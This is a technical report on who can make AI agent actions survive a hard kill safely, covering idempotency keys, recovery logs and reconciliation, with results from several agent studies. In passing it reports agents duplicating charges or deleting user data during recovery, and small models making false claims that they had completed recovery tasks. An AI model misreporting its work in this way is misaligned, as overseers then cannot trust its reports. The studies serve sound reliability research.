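# Who is responsible for making AI agent actions kill-safe: tool providers, framework developers, model developers or deployers

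## What a kill-safe action is and who stands behind it

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model pursues a goal by acting on other systems. The model writes a request, such as an order to reserve a seat or delete a file. Ordinary software around the model sends the request to an outside service and returns the reply to the model, which then chooses the next step. The loop runs until the task ends or something stops it. An operator may close the program, a cloud platform may reclaim the machine, or a spending limit may cut the agent off. Stopping the agent in these ways does not undo a payment it has already made or a message it has already sent.

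A *side effect* is a change an agent makes outside itself, such as a charge, a deleted file or a sent email. A *hard kill* stops the agent's process at once, with no chance to finish a step or clean up. A *kill-safe action* is one that leaves no harmful or unresolvable effect if a hard kill happens before, during or after it. The definition includes unresolvable effects because a payment is a problem if there is no way to find out whether it went through, even if it later proves correct.

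The case for stopping software this way is older than AI agents. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed that every component of a system have an external off switch that runs none of the component's code, such as the Unix command `kill -9` or the machine's power switch. Such a switch works even if the component is faulty. This makes it useful for agents too, since one reason to stop an agent quickly is that it is misbehaving. Because crashes are unavoidable and software has to survive them anyway, Candea and Fox saw little reason besides speed to keep a separate, orderly way of shutting down.

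The term "kill-safe" comes from research on programming languages. *Kill-Safe Synchronization Abstractions* (Flatt and Findler, 2004) applied it to operations that appear to happen completely or not at all, even when a task within a program is forcibly terminated. If two tasks share a queue and one is killed while changing it, the other may be left with a corrupted or frozen queue. At the time, only the run-time system, the software layer beneath the tasks, could reliably prevent this, for instance by delaying the kill until the queue was back in order. Flatt and Findler showed how programmers could build their own kill-safe objects on top of that layer. An agent and a hotel's booking system have no comparable layer beneath them. Different companies run the two, and neither can make the other's software wait.

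### Why effects outlast the process

An agent's process holds the text of the task so far, the agent's plan and some open network connections. A hotel booking is an entry in the hotel's database, on a computer the agent never controlled. Killing the process clears its memory and drops its connections but leaves the booking in the database. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep records between sessions, therefore treats external commitments as separate from the agent's memory, though it calls for each commitment to remain traceable to the record that authorised it.

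A kill is awkward to handle when it falls between sending a request and receiving the reply. The request may never have reached the service, the service may still be working on it, or the service may have carried it out and replied to a process that no longer exists. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists a similar fault, "timeout-after-dispatch", in which the connection times out after the server has begun or completed the action but before any response reaches the agent. A request that takes effect after its caller has stopped waiting is a *late commit*. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) injected this fault, among others, into simulated services to see when agents repeat an action.

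All of these cases look the same from the agent's side because each is a request with no answer. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for the software that runs agents, therefore forbids a restarted system from concluding that nothing happened or blindly sending the request again. The system keeps the outcome marked as unknown, but it may use a dependable receipt from the service to settle the outcome if the designers have provided a way to query that receipt.

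In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied what agents do after a program fails partway. They used recorded runs on AppWorld, a test environment of simulated applications in which an agent writes short programs for tasks such as filling shopping carts and placing orders. When a program failed partway, the changes it had already made remained, and the agent rewrote the program and carried on. In 143 cases, the database confirmed a partial execution and the researchers could judge what followed. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of these cases, or about 25% after weighting the sample to match the full pool of candidate cases (95% interval 16% to 34%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something already done, and the rest deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The agent had not repaired the damage by the end of the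 run in any of the 30 cases.

That figure does not apply directly to hard kills. Nearly all the confirmed cases come from one shopping application, the failures were errors in the agents' own code, and some of the wrong orders may have been ordinary planning mistakes. On the other hand, the agents in the study received an error message and kept their memory of the task, while an agent that starts up after a hard kill may have neither.

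### The safeguards and the parties

An operation has *idempotency* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Some operations are naturally idempotent, like setting an order's status to "cancelled". Others need an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries out the request at most once, even if it arrives several times. *Staging* means recording an action as pending, so that it takes effect only after a separate confirmation or a delay. *Expiry* is a time limit after which a pending action, hold or permission ends unless someone renews it. *Compensation* is a second action that offsets a completed one, such as refunding a charge.

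Early forms of several of these appear in Candea and Fox's design. Leases on resources expired, requests carried a time-to-live and a mark showing whether they were safe to repeat, and the system could apply compensating operations for those that were not. But Candea and Fox restricted the design to single installations, inside one data centre, that "do not span administrative domains", so one operator could impose every rule. An agent's requests pass from one organisation's systems into another's, so a safeguard may need parts from more than one organisation.

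The *tool provider* runs the service an agent acts on, or the interface to it, and so controls the resource, such as a seat, a room or an account balance. Only the tool provider can make the service refuse a duplicate, keep a booking provisional, release it at a deadline or accept a cancellation. The *framework developer* makes the software, also called a harness, that runs the model in a loop, calls tools and handles retries. It controls the loop and its log, so it determines whether any record of a request survives the kill.

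The *model developer* trains the model that chooses the agent's actions. Training may make a model more likely to check whether a payment went through before paying again, or to prefer a room with free cancellation, but the model can do nothing once the hard kill arrives. The *deployer* puts the agent to use and gives it its task, credentials and permissions. It decides which card the agent may charge, how much it may charge, and whether an employee looks into unfinished work.

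These labels vary in meaning between sources. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model to a particular use, whereas the EU's AI Act applies it to the organisation that uses the system. One company may also hold several roles. OpenAI trains models and makes Codex CLI, an agent harness. A bank that runs an agent on its own ledger is both tool provider and deployer, so it can build most of the safeguards itself. In other cases, a single task involves several tool providers that may have no dealings with one another, such as the airline, hotel, payment service and mail service involved in a trip.

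*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, calls the ability to turn an agent off a "critical backstop". It notes that stopping gracefully is hard partway through a sequence of actions, and suggests that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that warns people already invited to a meeting. The paper proposes practices for model developers, system deployers and users, and classes the providers of the interfaces an agent calls as third parties.

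### A trip, stopped after each step

Suppose a company's agent is arranging a trip for an employee. It reserves a refundable flight, books a hotel with a cancellation fee, charges the employee's card for the total and emails them a confirmation. This example is adapted from one that *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain a system for settling agents' actions together.

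| The kill comes just after | What remains in the world | Safeguard that would have helped | Party able to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the flight reservation | a seat that perhaps nobody will use | expiry | the airline |
| the hotel booking | the seat, and a room that costs money to give up | compensation | the hotel, which accepts the cancellation, and the framework developer, whose log keeps the booking number |
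| the card charge | both bookings and a payment the traveller has not heard about | idempotency | the payment service, which honours the key, and the framework developer, whose software saves it |
| the email | both bookings, the payment and a message nobody can recall | staging | the framework developer or the mail service |

The abandoned seat is the mildest of these cases. The fare is refundable, but someone has to request the refund, and the agent that might have done so is no longer running. If the reservation expired automatically at a deadline, nobody would have to request anything. The airline has to enforce that deadline, because a timer inside the agent's process stops when the process does.

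Compensation works for the hotel booking but does not restore the starting point, because the cancellation fee is lost. Someone has to decide whether paying the fee is better than keeping the room, and the deployer can do this in advance by limiting how much an automatic clean-up may spend. Earlier in the task, the model could have avoided the fee by choosing a room with free cancellation or by booking the hotel only after the card charge had succeeded.

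If the agent is killed after the card charge, little is left to fix, because the traveller has a flight, a room and a bill for both. The danger is that, if the machine failed, the framework may restart the task with a fresh agent that has no record of the charge and may well make it again. An idempotency key prevents this if the framework wrote the key to durable storage before sending the first request and attaches the same key to the second. The key also covers a kill during the charge. A *read-back*, meaning a query that checks whether an earlier request took effect, can miss a payment that is still in progress, but a payment service that honours the key will carry out only one of the two requests. A restart can also duplicate the flight and hotel bookings, and a key can help there only if the airline and the hotel accept one.

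Killing the agent after it sends the email does no damage if the trip was right, but the operator may have killed it because it booked the wrong week. The airline refunds the seat, the hotel takes its fee, and the payment service reverses the charge, but the traveller still has a message confirming the wrong dates. A second email can correct the first if the traveller reads it in time. Holding the message in an outbox until a person or an automatic check approves the bookings would prevent this. The framework can hold the message, as long as the outbox is outside the process that the operator kills, and the deployer has to say who or what approves the bookings.

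Which safeguard matters depends largely on whether anyone resumes the task. An idempotency key protects the traveller from a duplicate booking only when a new agent picks up where the old one stopped. An expiry date helps mostly when nobody resumes the task, and it can hinder a new agent that arrives late and finds the seat gone. A framework developer cannot tell in advance which will follow a kill, so a booking needs both safeguards to be safe in either case.

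### Who can, who should and who pays

Discussions of cases such as a restarted agent charging a card twice often confuse three questions: who can build a safeguard, who should build it, and who bears the loss if nobody does. The answer to the first depends on how the systems work. Preventing the second charge requires both the framework, which must store the idempotency key where it will survive the kill, and the payment service, which alone can recognise the key when it is repeated.

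Deciding who should build a safeguard takes judgement, and the ability to build it is only one consideration. Reed and colleagues start from the ordinary principle that those who control a process can answer for it. They argue that AI supply chains strain this principle because no single actor sees how the whole system works, so giving one party every duty would make it liable for things it does not know about or control. In the regulated fields they study, such as financial services, they would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible and allocate responsibility along the rest of the chain according to each actor's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

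Those criteria conflict when applied to tool providers. Reed and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the developer through the deployer and the user to a recipient, who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. A hotel that receives an agent's booking looks most like a recipient. It contributed nothing to the agent's conduct and may not know that an agent made the booking, which suggests that it owes nothing. Yet only the hotel can make the booking lapse automatically, so it ranks above everyone else on preventive capacity.

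Someone bears the loss even when nobody has decided who should. The traveller bears the second charge until somebody refunds it, the holder of the card that guaranteed the room pays the cancellation fee, and the airline loses a sale if the abandoned seat stays off the market until departure. These parties may have had no way to prevent the loss. A contract or a court may later move the cost to another party, which gives that party a reason to want the missing safeguard but doesn't change who can build it. A deployer that has to reimburse every double charge still cannot make a payment service honour idempotency keys. It can only ask the service to do so or switch to one that does.

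## Idempotency: making a repeated action harmless

When a hard kill cuts an agent off in the middle of a payment, whoever restarts the task has to decide whether to send the payment again. Resending it could charge the customer twice, but the payment might never be made otherwise. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that a caller can easily perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by repeating the request until the service confirms it. Performing it exactly once is harder, because the caller must be able to repeat the request without repeating its effect, which an idempotency key makes possible.

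### How a key works

The framework and the tool provider share the work:

1. The framework creates one key for one intended action, such as charging the card for this trip, and saves the key where a kill cannot erase it.
2. The framework sends the request with the key attached.
3. The tool provider's service looks the key up. If the key is new, the service makes the charge and stores the key and the result together with it.
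4. If the same key arrives again, the service skips the charge and returns the stored result.

The model does not need to be involved. The deployer is responsible for choosing services that accept idempotency keys and for restarting the task under the same account, since providers generally check a key only within the account that first used it.

The key carries no meaning, and Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a guide for programmers using the payment company's service, advises generating a long random string so that two actions never share a key by accident. Stripe's service also compares each repeat with the original request and returns an error if the details differ. Without that check, a program that mistakenly attached an old key to a new purchase would receive the old receipt and never make the purchase. Many services expect the key in a part of the request called the Idempotency-Key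 header. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin describe this header in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets internet protocols, but it is not yet a standard.

Only the tool provider can ensure that the key is stored together with the charge. If the service made the charge and crashed before it stored the key, a repeat would charge the card again. If it stored the key first and crashed before charging, it would treat the repeat as a duplicate of a charge that never happened. The service avoids both problems by recording the charge and the key in one database transaction, so either both survive a crash or neither does.

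The service also has to handle a repeat that arrives while the original is still running. According to *API idempotency* by Adyen, another payment company, that repeat gets an error meaning that the request is already processed or in progress. Adyen warns that the mechanism depends on a data store of past keys. If the store fails, callers can wait and try later, or they can send the request without a key and lose the protection against duplicates.

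The timeline below follows the card charge from the trip in the previous section. In both columns, the kill comes after the payment service charges the card and before the framework receives the reply.

| Time | Without a key | With a saved key |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The framework sends the charge | The framework saves key K, then sends the charge with K |
| 10:00:02 | The payment service charges the card | The payment service charges the card and stores K with the receipt |
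| 10:00:03 | A hard kill stops the agent | A hard kill stops the agent |
| 10:05:00 | The framework starts a new agent, which finds no record of a payment and requests one | The framework restarts the task and finds K in its log with no result beside it |
| 10:05:01 | The payment service charges the card again | The framework resends the charge with K, and the payment service returns the stored receipt |
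| Outcome | Two charges | One charge |

The same restart procedure also works if the kill comes after the framework saves K but before any request leaves the machine. In that case, sending the request with K after the restart makes the only charge, so the framework doesn't need to determine which case occurred.

### How a key fails

The protection disappears if the framework creates a new key each time it sends the request, because the payment service treats a new key as a new purchase. A programmer can easily make this mistake by generating the key right next to the code that sends the request. AWS's software for resumable workflows replays saved steps after an interruption, and AWS warns users that a key generated outside a saved step changes on replay and defeats the check. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, the company's newer interface generates a key when the caller supplies none.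 This does not help a framework that did not save the key, because it cannot send the same key again after a kill.

A correct key can also arrive too late. Suppose nobody restarts the killed task for 30 hours. The framework correctly finds K in its log and sends it again, but Stripe's older interface, which still covers most of its services, treats a request as a repeat only within 24 hours of the original. If Stripe has deleted K by then, it can't recognise the repeat and charges the card a second time.

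Payment providers keep idempotency keys for very different lengths of time. Nuvei keeps them for 15 minutes and tells merchants that it will process a later repeat as a new request. Mangopay keeps them for 24 hours and Adyen for at least seven days. The period is 30 days in Stripe's newer interface and in TrueLayer's *Add idempotency to your payments requests*. Amazon Pay promises in *Idempotency* to store keys indefinitely. A framework that connects to several of these services therefore needs to record when it first sent each key and how long the provider will honour it.

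Once a key has expired, the framework should stop resending the request and use a read-back instead. After 30 hours the payment has almost certainly either gone through or failed, so the read-back is unlikely to miss one that is still in progress. This works provided that the key lasts longer than any request can stay in progress, and a fifteen-minute key may be too short. If the original request is stuck for an hour and the restarted agent's repeat goes through first, the original will arrive after the key has expired, and the service will carry it out as well.

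Keys can also be limited to one region. Adyen does not check for a repeated key across its regional systems. According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, repeating a key in the same region does not launch a second virtual machine, but repeating it in a different region does. This matters after a kill because an outage in one region is a common reason to restart work in another.

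Providers differ in how they handle a repeated request after a failure. Stripe's older interface stores the first response, even if it was a server error, and returns it to every repeat. The newer one retries the failed work without repeating any part that succeeded. To retry with the older interface, a framework has to create a new key, and it should first make sure that the failed attempt had no effect.

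### When checking is not enough

Checking whether the last attempt succeeded before every retry seems to let an agent do without idempotency keys. Li tested how well this works, and the result is the most detailed evidence available on who can prevent duplicates.

The tests ran in LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, database records and software deployment. Agents received ordinary office tasks, such as billing three customers for an invoice and notifying the finance department. The sandbox interfered with one chosen request in each faulty run, and a hidden ledger recorded every effect that followed. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. The tests covered nine recent models from five providers, first in a minimal harness that Li wrote. Some also ran in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot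 CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. The tests totalled 25,930 episodes.

LIMBO has twelve fault modes. Four give the agent the same timeout, whether the request never runs, runs but loses its reply, runs 90 seconds later, or runs after a random delay of between 40 seconds and two hours. Two others give the agent a server error, and the request may or may not have taken effect. In another, a batch write to a database times out with half the rows written. In *redelivery*, the network delivers one request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success. The other four are plain failures, such as a rate limit or a renamed field, in which nothing runs. These led to duplicates in only 0.4% of episodes.

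Li proves mathematically that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late commits. Suppose a request without a key times out. It may never run, or it may still be on its way. Until it runs, every query the agent can make returns the same answer in both cases. An agent that is sure to finish its task must at some point resend a request that never runs. Because it cannot tell the two cases apart, it also resends when the original is still on its way, and both requests take effect.

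Let *T* be the time within which the agent always finishes if the original request never ran, and let *λ* be the lag before a completed action shows up in a read-back. The agent will create a duplicate whenever the original request is delayed by more than *T* + *λ*. For example, an agent that always finishes within ten minutes, using a service whose listings lag by three minutes, will duplicate any request that runs more than 13 minutes late. The agent can avoid this only if it gives up the guarantee of finishing (for instance, by asking a person) or knows the longest time a request can stay in progress. Few services publish that limit, but if the agent knows it is *Δ*, it can wait for *Δ* + *λ* and then trust the read-back.

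Li's other proposition is that keys are sufficient. It assumes a service that acts on each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent resends the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it. The service lets at most one copy take effect, and the acknowledgement confirms that one did. This holds whether the request never ran, had already run, was delayed, stopped halfway or arrived twice.

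The experiments followed this pattern closely. The table gives the results for the six frontier models, the strongest in the study, when each request had an effect the agent could not see or an extra effect it did not ask for.

| Fault | What the agent saw | What the service did | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | a timeout | ran the request | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | a server error | ran the request | 8% |
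| Late commit | a timeout | ran the request 90 seconds later | 56% |
| Redelivery | a success | ran the request twice | 74% |

Frontier models did well on lost acknowledgements because they nearly always checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated 18% of these requests and 47% of those with a misleading error. But checking did not protect against late commits, where the original action takes effect after the check. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a product announcement on a simulated LinkedIn, received a timeout, looked at the list of posts, found nothing and published again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending also created a duplicate. Most had waited for the service's documented display lag, but they counted it from the error, before the original request had run.

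Li also estimated how much each factor contributed to predicting which episodes would have duplicates. For faults that an immediate read-back could settle, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variance. For the other faults, the *tool contract* accounted for 81% and the model for only 8%. A tool contract is what a tool promises its callers, including whether it accepts keys and how they can check a result. Li divided the faults this way after registering the study plan. In the registered analysis, which pools them, the contract accounted for 36% and the model for 9%, with most of the rest going to the type of fault. The 53% also depends on including weak models. When only strong models took part, the model and the contract mattered about equally for faults that a read-back could settle.

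A read-back that misses recent effects can be worse than none. Writes with no read-back led to duplicates in 13% of episodes, compared with 28% when the read-back was immediate and 31% when it lagged. Agents that couldn't check usually asked the simulated human operator, who could see what had happened, whereas agents that could check trusted the empty result.

### What changed when every tool accepted keys

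In LIMBO's original contract, only two of the eleven kinds of write that create something new on every call accept a key. Li then gave all eleven a key option and otherwise changed only the tool descriptions that mention it. The agents attached a key in 98% of the faulty episodes without further prompting, and the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Duplicates after late commits fell from 61% to 9%, and those after redelivery fell from 74% to 7%. This is stronger evidence than the variance figures because Li changed the contract directly and kept the tasks, models and faults the same.

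The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. None of the 432 late commits where the agent resent the request with its original key produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

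Waiting was a good substitute for keys only when delays were short and predictable. When every late commit ran after exactly 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes before checking achieved exactly-once success in 99% of episodes, meaning that the agent completed the task and no required action happened more than once. Keys, combined with a software guard that attached them automatically, reached 93%. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting five minutes achieved 67%. Waiting an hour achieved 84% but stretched the average episode to almost 50 simulated minutes. Keys with the guard reached 94%, with an average episode of a minute and a half.

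Many programs for calling online services automatically resend a request after a timeout. When Li added this behaviour without idempotency keys, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The software had repeated the action before any error reached the model. A framework developer can remove this source of duplicates without anyone else's cooperation by turning off automatic retries for requests that carry no key.

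Li also reproduced the wrapper from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, which runs a read-back before it allows any retry. The wrapper changed exactly-once success by −1 to +3 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper describes the check as best-effort protection that leaves a small window for duplicates when a service does not accept keys. This limitation partly explains the result, because the window was not small in LIMBO's late commits.

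Li tested the limit of agent-side software with an artificial helper that had information on every request still in progress. Exactly-once success reached only 87%, almost entirely because the helper could not stop the network from delivering a request twice to a service without keys. When the guard attached a key to every write, exactly-once success reached 99% across the same broad mix of faults.

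These results come from one preprint by one researcher, using simulated services and a simulated operator. LIMBO injected faults, so its percentages describe what happens once a fault occurs, not how often real services commit late. The tasks also ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed it, duplicates after late commits rose from 58% to 71% in the matched episodes, so ordinary instructions may produce worse results. Li also describes a separate study by Shengyao Sun that gives some independent support for keys. In that study, five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key.

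For hard kills, the most important limit is that the experiments never killed an agent. As in Trofimov and Novikov's study, the agents kept their memory of the task, including any key they had used. The 98% rate at which agents attached keys is therefore little evidence of whether a new agent would attach the *same* key as its predecessor. The mathematical results carry over better, because a repeated request looks the same to the service whether it comes from the old process or a new one, but they also require the key to survive.

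### Should the tool or the framework own the key?

Whereas Li emphasizes the tool contract, Pan (2026) argues in *Agent Idempotency Is an Orchestration Contract, Not a Tool Property* that the responsibility belongs to the orchestration layer, the part of the framework that decides which calls to run and in what order. Pan starts with a customer who was charged three times even though the tool, the database and the payment company all supported idempotency keys. After an interruption, a model may request the same charge again. An ordinary program would retry with the old key, which is still in memory, but the model makes a fresh decision and the framework gives the new call a new identifier. Every downstream service then treats the charge as a legitimate new purchase.

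Pan proposes that the framework build each key from identifiers for the run, the step, the tool and the business object, such as an order number. The model supplies none of these. The framework saves the key before making the call and applies the rule the system's owner has set for that tool. If the same action comes up again, the framework may return the earlier result, refuse the call, or ask a person to approve a deliberate repeat.

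This disagreement matters most when choosing what goes into the key. The wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes its key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content of the request and a rounded time. A restarted agent could get a different key because its identifier or the rounded time has changed. A model that rewords a payment description would also change the key. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) raises the opposite danger, that two requests may be identical because the user wants the action twice. Someone who orders two identical gift cards in separate purchases should receive both.

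Building the key from the position in the workflow avoids these problems when the workflow has fixed steps. But many agents plan as they go, and after a restart the model may reach the payment by another route. The framework then has to determine whether "pay the deposit" and "charge the card for the hotel" are the same step. If it matches steps too loosely, it will block purchases the user wanted, and if it matches them too strictly, it will let duplicates through. Pan does not explain how a framework should match steps when the plan is free-form, and supports the design with scenarios rather than measurements.

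Other software companies divide the work differently. Oracle lets developers mark a tool in its agent framework, locus, so that the framework blocks repeated calls. The check works only within a single run, so it doesn't block a call repeated after a restart that begins a new run. Diagrid's *How do I avoid duplicate tool calls with both a tool gateway*, a vendor help page, recommends that the layer running the agent own idempotency. But Diagrid's *What architectural patterns does Catalyst recommend for ensuring idempotency*, which covers the company's own platform for running agents, says that the platform may execute a call more than once and that idempotency "remains your responsibility". The responsibility therefore falls to the customer, usually the deployer or a developer working for it.

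*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026; a different Pan) proposes making idempotency keys compulsory. Every tool that changes something would have to accept a key, and each tool's description would list the input fields used to compute it. A call repeated with the same key within a set period, 24 hours by default, would return the earlier result. Pan and Hou call this a "framework-level guarantee", rather than an optional feature of each tool. They built the design into a commercial system for managing work orders, with 85 tools, 40 of which change data.

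In a trial of 50 tasks, the new interface raised the success rate from 64% to 88%. This offers no evidence about the keys, because the interface also changed how the tools search, report errors and suggest next steps, and the comparison did not count duplicates. The same company runs the tools, the software that checks the keys and the database behind them, so in the terms used here it is both the tool provider and the framework developer. It can therefore enforce a rule that an independent framework could not impose on an airline or a bank. Computing keys from input fields also brings back the problem that a user may intend two identical requests.

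Even with a stable key, the framework depends on the tool contract. If the kill comes before the reply, the framework has no earlier result to return to the model and must contact the service, which may ignore keys. The framework also depends on the contract when a request is redelivered, because the duplicate arises after the request has left the framework. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* (tianpan.co, 2026), from the same site as Pan's essay, treats exactly-once behaviour as a tool-contract problem that better prompts cannot solve.

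The tool contract cannot replace the framework either. Once every tool in LIMBO accepted keys, the remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys, the failure Pan describes. Li also recommends that harnesses fix one key for each intended action and use it in place of any new key the model supplies on a retry. The choice of harness made almost no difference in LIMBO, with duplicate rates between 26% and 30% under the original contract, but those harnesses did not manage keys the way Pan proposes, so the result does not test that proposal.

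On this evidence, tool providers' lack of support for keys is the more pressing gap. Agents readily used keys when tools offered them, but nothing on the agent's side could make up for a tool that did not. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard by which agents discover and call tools, has no standard place for a key. After a hard kill, though, the key saved by the framework is just as necessary as the tool's support for keys.

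### What a key leaves undone

An idempotency key only prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice, so it does not help when an operator stops the work for good. It does not release the seat, cancel the room or return the money. It also does not stop a payment that is already on its way, so a charge sent at 10:00:00 may still go through at 10:01:30, after the kill.

The operator also can't safely use the key to find out whether the payment happened. Resending the request with the same key returns the receipt if the original went through, but makes the unwanted payment if the original never arrived. A service can avoid this by offering a query that looks up the result of a key without carrying out the request. Mangopay has one, although it works only for 24 hours after the original request. Without such a query, the operator has to search the list of payments, and search it again later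 if the charge could still be in progress.

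## Recovery records: what a framework can restore after a kill

To search a payment service for a charge, an operator has to know that the agent tried to make one. A hard kill erases the agent's memory of the attempt, so the framework must already have recorded the attempt in storage outside the process. Frameworks that keep such records and use them to continue interrupted tasks provide *durable execution*. Databases have long protected their data in a similar way, by writing each change to a log before making it.

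### Intent, call, result

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. The framework writes its intent to durable storage: the tool, the details of the request and an identifier for the action. It waits until the storage confirms the write.
2. The framework calls the tool.
3. The framework writes the tool's reply next to the intent.

After a kill, the restarted framework *replays* the log. If the log has a result for a call, the framework reuses it instead of calling the tool. If the log has no intent, the framework never called the tool, because it always waits for step 1 to finish first, so it can safely make the call. If the log has an intent but no result, the kill came between steps 1 and 3, and the tool may or may not have acted.

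An agent's log also needs to include the model's decisions. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that replay assumes a program will do the same thing twice, whereas a model that restarts a task may plan it differently. The paper proposes logging every model output and every tool response. The framework could then repeat the old agent's decisions up to the kill without calling the model, so a payment requested before the kill would keep its original identifier. This would make it much easier to match a restarted agent's steps to earlier ones, but the paper presents the idea as a vision and does not test it.

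Without those decisions, the framework cannot reliably determine whether a new request repeats an old one. Trofimov and Novikov examined how well comparing the requests' contents would identify repeats. In 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly they compared, every harmful request matched an earlier successful one. But in 30 episodes, the same rule matched requests that the task needed, for instance when an agent had emptied a shopping cart and had to add the same product again. In a pilot with one small model and 17 episodes, they asked the model to label its own operations. This did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated operations new labels.

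### Why a log cannot close the gap alone

If the agent is killed while paying for the trip, the log is identical whether the request never left the machine or the payment service had already charged the card. Any recovery rule based only on the log therefore leads to the same action in both cases, which will be wrong in one of them.

The exception is a log kept in the same database as the effect, as when a bank runs an agent on its own ledger, because one transaction can cover both the effect and its log entry. In other cases, the tool provider has to supply the missing information.

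Akka sells software for running agents, and its guide *How do you retry an agent step without repeating its side effect?* makes the stronger claim that the log prevents a second call from the agent's side even if the provider accepts no keys. This is true once the log holds a result, but Akka's software writes the record when the call completes, and a kill can come just before that. Akka recommends marking a call unresolved if its outcome is unknown and letting a person decide. That avoids a duplicate, but the person still needs evidence from the provider.

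In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what a framework should do when it cannot change what the provider offers. Their recovery program keeps a list of every situation consistent with the evidence so far. It can query the service, send a request, wait, compensate for an earlier action or hand the task to a person. It rejects any action that could add a violation, such as a duplicate, in any situation on the list, however unlikely that situation is. It declares the task complete only if the goal is safely met in all of them.

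For the interrupted card charge, the list has three entries: the request never ran, it ran, or it is still in progress. Resending it without a key could charge the card twice in the last two cases, so the program rejects that action. If an up-to-date query finds no charge, the program can rule out the second case. If the provider guarantees a maximum processing time and another query after that time still finds no charge, the program can also rule out the third case and safely send the charge.

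Zhu and colleagues tested this approach on 20 simulated scenarios, with 37 variants that differed in what had really happened. They compared four recovery strategies, ranging from fixed rules to a planner that looked several steps ahead. All four safely completed 28 of the 37 variants and could show that they had. A control that stopped immediately succeeded on two variants, both of which were already complete when it started.

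The nine failures show what the log lacked. Three variants had no query that could settle the outcome, and in one of these the action had succeeded but the recovery program could not confirm it. In two others, the effect could arrive after the deadline. Two more began with a risk of duplicates, one provider failed to recheck an expired permission, and one task had too small a budget. Better planning helped little. The planner used four fewer fee units than the 192 used by the rules, but took 9.5 seconds of computation in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules.

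In a second test, two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and glm-4.7-flash, chose the recovery actions while the same safety check blocked unsafe ones. Each model handled 29 variants twice, once with the evidence alone and once with the planner's recommendation as well. They completed 30 of 58 episodes with the recommendation and 9 of 58 without it. They proposed 123 unsafe actions and made 76 false claims that they had finished with the recommendation, compared with 317 and 218 without it.

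The fixed rules, which use no model, completed 28 of the full 37 variants, so they must have completed at least 20 of those 29. Each model completed 15 with the planner's help. The comparison is rough because the models were limited to eight proposals per episode, but it gives framework developers a reason to put recovery rules in ordinary code rather than leave recovery to a small model.

These results depend on the recovery program having a complete list of the ways each simulated service could behave, including possible delays. Real providers publish little of this information. The safety guarantee would fail if the list omitted what had actually happened. Zhu and colleagues also tested the planner on the same scenarios they had used to develop it.

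### What recovery takes, and what it costs

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) comes closer to a real hard kill. Xu terminated running processes at chosen points on Windows and Linux and compared the log with a separate record of what had happened. The actions added alerts, updated support tickets and changed case statuses in a test database that accepted idempotency keys and answered queries about past requests. Xu had collected the models' requests in advance, so the experiment did not test how a model behaves after a restart.

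The full system combined a log, idempotency keys and *reconciliation*, which means querying the service after a crash to settle unfinished entries. Xu then removed parts of it, and the table gives the results on each operating system.

| What Xu measured | Full system | With a part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes after the effect whose outcome stayed unknown | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
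| Effects with no finished entry in the log | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the log |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the log |

Removing reconciliation caused no duplicates, because the keys still prevented them, but the system could no longer determine whether an interrupted action had succeeded. This uncertainty matters most to an operator who has permanently stopped the task.

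The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. On the Windows machine, which wrote to an external USB drive, it added about 0.09 seconds to the median action time and raised the 95th percentile by 1.3 seconds. The added median delay is minor for an agent that spends several seconds choosing each step. The study is an early preprint by one author, and its 7,513 trials per operating system reused only 24 cases.

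*UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents recovering from faults, also found that agent-side safeguards were not enough. When idempotency was handled on the agent's side and only some services removed duplicates, agents recovered in 33% of the trials that counted. When every service removed duplicates, they recovered in 97%, and none of the 960 trials produced a duplicate.

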